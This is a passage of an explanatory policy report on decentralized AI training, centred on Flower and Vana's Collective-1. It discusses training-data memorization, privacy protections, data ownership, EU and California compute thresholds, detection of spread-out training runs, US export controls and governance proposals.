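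Centralized models also memorize text, so the question for Flower is whether federated training reduces memorization. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear sign that it does. They compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how often prompts led it to output training text, including close paraphrases. On dialogue, the task most like private chats, the rate was 3.99 percent with federated training and 3.42 percent with centralized training. On summarization, federated training had the lower rate, 0.43 percent compared with 0.56 percent.

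All three experiments used fine-tuning, and a message may leave a weaker trace when it is a tiny part of 140 billion tokens. But if Flower added the contributed text in a short final stage, as the dates suggest, the experiments match Collective-1's training fairly closely.

The usual protections cover different weak points. Secure aggregation hides each participant's changes from the server. In the simplest version, two participants agree on a random number $r$, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts:

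$$(\Delta_1 + r) + (\Delta_2 - r) = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2.$$

The server can compute the sum but not either part, so it can't use one participant's changes to reconstruct the text that produced them. This doesn't prevent the attacks above, which require only the averaged model.

Trusted execution environments protect data while a machine is processing it. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Vana acknowledges, and also whoever approves the program that runs inside. If that program trains a model and releases it, any data the model has memorized is released too, so Vana calls the approval step "the real control".

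Of the three methods, only differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal. During training, a program caps the influence of each example or each person's data and adds random noise, so the model comes out nearly the same with or without that data. Guo and colleagues found that this greatly reduced leakage but made the model worse at learning from the text. That would be a serious drawback for Collective-1, whose selling point was what it could learn from private data. Neither company has said which protections, if any, it used.

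### Ownership and other people's words

Vana's legal case starts from the claim that users own their data. Kazlauskas compared a platform to a parking lot, which does not own the cars parked in it. On this view, terms of service give the platform a license to use the data, and privacy laws let users take a copy elsewhere.

The argument is sound for what a person writes herself. Reddit's terms give the company the right to train AI on users' posts, as Dr_Jeff (2026) records in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, written for a project that annotates terms of service. But that right doesn't prevent a user from licensing her own comments to someone else.

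Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its data-export system, according to Best of AI's *Vana plans to let users rent out their Reddit data*, a machine-written summary of an April 2024 TechCrunch article. Reddit's policy for academic researchers, which the Canadian writer Stephen Downes has quoted, forbids them to redistribute models trained on Reddit data. Releasing Collective-1 as open source would be much the same thing, though it is doubtful that such a rule binds someone who exported only her own account.

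The parking-lot comparison fails for private messages, because a conversation has more than one author. When a Telegram user uploads a chat, she also uploads her friends' messages, including anything they said about their health or families. The Reddit DataDAO promised to verify contributors' consent, but that promise does not cover the people who wrote to them. European law gives people the right to obtain and move data they have provided. This right is narrower than ownership, and moving the data must not harm the rights of others.

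Differential privacy helps these people less than it helps contributors. If five members of a group chat each upload it, limiting any one uploader's influence still leaves the other four copies of every message. Removing other people's messages before training would be safer, but the incomplete conversations that remained would be worse training text.

SCB 10X reported that Vana's decentralized design lets each user act as her own "data processor", so no central company has that legal role. Vana's guide, however, says that a DataDAO's owner is the data controller under the GDPR, the European privacy law, and must handle consent and deletion requests. If a contributor uploaded a friend's messages, the friend would therefore have to learn of the upload and which DataDAO received it before she could ask for their removal.

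### Taking data back

Even a successful request has limited effect. Under the guide, the owner must stop hosting the files and work with Vana to clear any copies from its query system, but there is no step for a model already trained on them. Revoking Flower's license would stop future use of the Reddit data, but the data's influence would remain spread across Collective-1's 7 billion parameters. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without the data. If the weights were public, as the proposal's word "open-source" implies, other people could keep using the old version.

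FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts design from the American research institute Ai2, makes removing data much easier. Each data owner trains its own expert separately, and the experts are then merged. If an owner withdraws, its expert can be taken out and the rest of the model still works. The main drawback is that every expert is as large as a full standalone model. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that a Danish group has reduced this problem by replacing most experts with much smaller add-ons. The group's version got better results than one with full-size experts and used less than a third of the parameters.

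The design would suit DataDAOs fairly well, since each pool could train its own expert, and a vote to revoke a license would then have a real effect on the model. It would do less for an individual, because the Reddit pool's expert would mix the writing of 140,000 people, and removing one person's writing would still mean retraining the expert.

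## What decentralized training means for compute thresholds and export controls

Governments have mostly overseen the most capable AI models through compute, the chips and arithmetic that training requires. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats four reasons from earlier research: governments can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips. Large training runs have also been easy to notice because they use so much power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households.

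Training on scattered GPUs could weaken monitoring more than compute thresholds or export controls. Compute thresholds place duties on a developer once a model's training passes a set number of FLOP, wherever the chips are. Monitoring depends on finding large data centers, so it becomes less effective if developers can train without them. Export controls limit who can buy the chips, which developers still need if they spread training across many sites.

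### The thresholds, and how far below them Collective-1 probably is

The EU has two compute thresholds for AI models. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the lower one at $10^{23}$ FLOP. A model trained with more than that counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, among other duties. The AI Act sets the upper threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", according to the copy of the guidelines that PPC Land (2025) posted. The provider must then also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that releasing a model as open source can remove some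 of the duties that apply at the lower threshold, but not the additional ones for models with systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but appear not to have changed the compute thresholds.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the law requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US federal order used the same threshold for its reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025.

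Photon-7B was far below all of these. Sani and colleagues reported 95.6 hours on 32 H100s. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the run's compute could not have exceeded

$$32 \times 95.6 \times 3600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is about 1/900 of the EU's upper threshold and about one ninth of the lower one. At the 7.1 percent efficiency in the corrected paper, the actual figure would be about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

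Neither company has published Collective-1's compute, but a standard approximation gives a rough idea. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, following the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, takes about $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Developers often train small models on much more text than that. Collective-1 would have passed $10^{23}$ FLOP at about 2.4 trillion tokens and the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ at about 240 trillion. To reach the higher figure in the five weeks between the announcement and WIRED's report, Flower would have needed more than 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent efficiency. The systemic-risk rules therefore almost certainly don't apply to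 Collective-1.

The lower threshold is less certain, but it would matter more to the people who contributed data, because they have no public summary of the training content. But the duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If Flower and Vana never released Collective-1, they probably don't have to publish a summary.

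### Finding a run and the developer responsible for it

A compute threshold has little effect if the developer doesn't report the run and the regulator doesn't know about it. The regulator's chance of finding out depends heavily on whether the chips are in a few large data centers or many small sites.

Large companies already train across several data centers, partly because it is hard to get enough power in one place. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Each site is still a conspicuous building with an enormous electricity supply, and one company directs the work, so linking the sites makes oversight only slightly harder. When training is spread across many small sites, no single building stands out and each operator sees only a share of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training continues to scale, regulators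 could become unable to physically detect frontier runs within a decade.

Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralized" for training on a community's computers with no central coordinator. Photon relied on a central server, so it was not decentralized by that definition. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project, or the consortium itself, as the responsible provider, depending on the facts and the contracts. For Collective-1, the provider would be Flower, Vana or their partnership, and presumably not the thousands of people who uploaded files.

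A network that nobody runs would be much harder to regulate, because it would have no obvious provider and no one who could switch it off. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralized, though some startups were aiming for it.

The nearest large example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train by joining through a blockchain, without approval. The run still had people in charge. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe choosing the training text, extending the schedule when too few participants joined, and reducing the size of the updates when progress stalled. They published the model under their own names, so a regulator could easily have found them.

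### Whether internet training can catch up

The largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), published that December. But they were growing faster. Their compute had risen about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent fivefold a year at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

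$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}.$$

Epoch AI estimated that internet training would need five and a half years to catch up with centralized training, and judged that this was unlikely to happen this decade. Its doubts were mainly about hardware. It expected known methods of reducing communication to allow much larger runs.

One cost of averaging does grow with the number of participants. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Put differently, eight sites needed 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 sites would need

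$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 6$$

times as much compute as one data center. Nobody has tested this anywhere near 10,000 sites, so the six is only a rough guide. Epoch AI considered the penalty significant but affordable, since a network could train for longer or recruit more machines.

Recruiting GPU owners is the harder part. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world, of which the largest data centers each held less than 2 percent. Much of the rest may sit idle at times, but its owners would have to agree to lend it. To gauge how much people might contribute, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would come to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the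 same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concluded that the largest training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. That seems too high given its own figures. The largest network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, was already running at $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, so it would need to grow less than threefold to match Folding@home. Measured from Templar, the range is closer to 3 to 300 times. Kryś and colleagues also point out that Folding@home is an imperfect guide, because simulating proteins and training a language model place very different demands on the hardware.

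However, a training run can cross the EU's legal threshold without reaching the frontier, because the frontier moves every year while the threshold stays at $10^{25}$ FLOP until someone changes it. A network the size of Folding@home could cross it and still be far behind the leading companies. Epoch AI made the related point that training over the internet limits how much regulation can achieve if enforcement depends on large data centers.

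### The larger runs since then

Three projects have trained models with many more parameters than Collective-1, but only one of the three carried out a complete training run. The compute figures below for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B use the $6ND$ approximation.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Compute, FLOP | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-7B | 7 billion | C4 | at most $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ | complete |
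| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | complete |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | two-day demonstration |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107 billion | WikiText-103 | not published | 4,000-step experiment |

Covenant-72B is the most important of these. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and exchanged results after every 30 local training steps. To shrink these exchanges, the software divided each site's changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. An ordinary exchange sends every number at 32 bits, so these exchanges were about 146 times smaller, or $(4096 \times 32)/(64 \times 14)$. The software kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to later rounds.

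The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and 80.6 percent on HellaSwag, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. It was trained on a little over half as much text. But Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in data and training recipe as well as in where the chips were. The result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, about three years behind the companies with data centers.

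Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of the compute set by the EU's upper threshold. It was no larger than the biggest internet training runs Epoch AI had counted three months earlier, which used up to $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of around $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Orion-100B, later that year, was a much smaller effort.

In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model split into 16 pieces, so each participant needed only a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, instead of enough memory for the whole model. Three copies of the model ran on 48 chips in five American data centers. While training, the system ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one building, which is fast for ordinary internet links. Cruz stopped the run after two days because of the cost and calls it a demonstration. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on 20 tokens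 per parameter would take about seven years.

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report training DiLoCoX-107B on 160 GPUs, using software to slow the connections to one gigabit per second. Their method processed text 357 times as fast as conventional training on the same slow links. They call the drop in quality negligible, but the loss was 4.20, against 3.90 for conventional training, which means a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. The method still processed only 3,728 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. The model's recent publicity is for a new public run by one of the organizations involved, which CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) announced in March 2026. The notice was promotional and gave no results.

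WIRED consulted several experts about Collective-1, including Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, according to CSET's *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025). She thought the approach would probably keep struggling to match the frontier but could become a way to follow it quickly. Covenant-72B supports the first half of that forecast, but it trails the frontier by three years, which is not especially quick. A model that far behind can still be useful, and anyone can download this one.

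### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, including the H100, to China and some other countries. On 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that customers use remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, said it aimed to stop companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

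Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send covered chips anywhere if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists new license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

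"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about $989 \times 16$, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Photon-7B's 32 chips come to about 4 percent of that limit.

The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer that pools several medium-sized sites may therefore still exceed the limit. It is unclear whether federated training makes sites "linked", because the sites work on one model but may exchange results only once every 500 steps. Morrison Foerster identifies how the rule combines sites as a key issue for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

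Decentralized training plausibly weakens export controls, because a country that cannot assemble one giant cluster could combine smaller ones, including clusters of older chips. The DiLoCoX experiment suggests this is possible. Its lead researchers worked at a China Mobile subsidiary and used A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market after the first controls in 2022.

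These controls also don't cover the methods themselves. Photon's code is public, and US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. Two of Photon's authors had affiliations with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Zhejiang University as well as Cambridge, but restrictions on particular institutions apply only to items the rules cover. In the November rule, BIS also removed a category created in January 2025 for controlling the weights of certain AI models.

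Decentralized training can combine chips from different places, but it doesn't increase the total supply. Photon-7B needed H100s and Covenant-72B needed B200s, and export controls cover both. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to stay relevant for this reason, and add that the largest companies can adopt any useful low-communication method themselves. Spreading chips over eight sites can also waste a third of their work, a loss that matters most to a country short of advanced chips. On present evidence, decentralized training makes the controls somewhat less effective at preventing large training runs, but a country with far fewer chips would still be at a serious disadvantage.

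### What researchers propose

Because small sites are hard to spot, most proposals rely on information that doesn't depend on the size of a building. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. A run large enough to worry a regulator still needs a lot of expensive hardware, and many people will know about it. Rahman also proposes cluster thresholds that count memory as well as speed. Counting memory makes sense because in systems like Photon each site has to hold the whole model, though Orion-100B shows this requirement may not last.

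Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor large workloads, and they suggest that some of the checks could be built into chips. They consider progress on these measures too slow. They also suggest that export controls pay more attention to memory speed and to the links between chips inside a server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that casts doubt on networking restrictions, because training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between machines. The two positions are partly compatible because low-communication methods reduce traffic between sites, but Photon-7B and Covenant-72B still depended on groups of eight closely connected GPUs at each site.

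The same review describes a more radical objection from a researcher named Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This seems too pessimistic while large models still need specialized chips from a handful of manufacturers, but it would be more convincing if people could train them on ordinary home computers.

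Stricter monitoring could also burden projects that pose little risk. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in decentralized training, particularly access to private data that owners won't hand to a large AI company, and cite Flower's and Vana's work as examples. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. A rule requiring every site with eight H100s to register would cover many universities and hospitals, including some that want to train models about the size of Collective-1.
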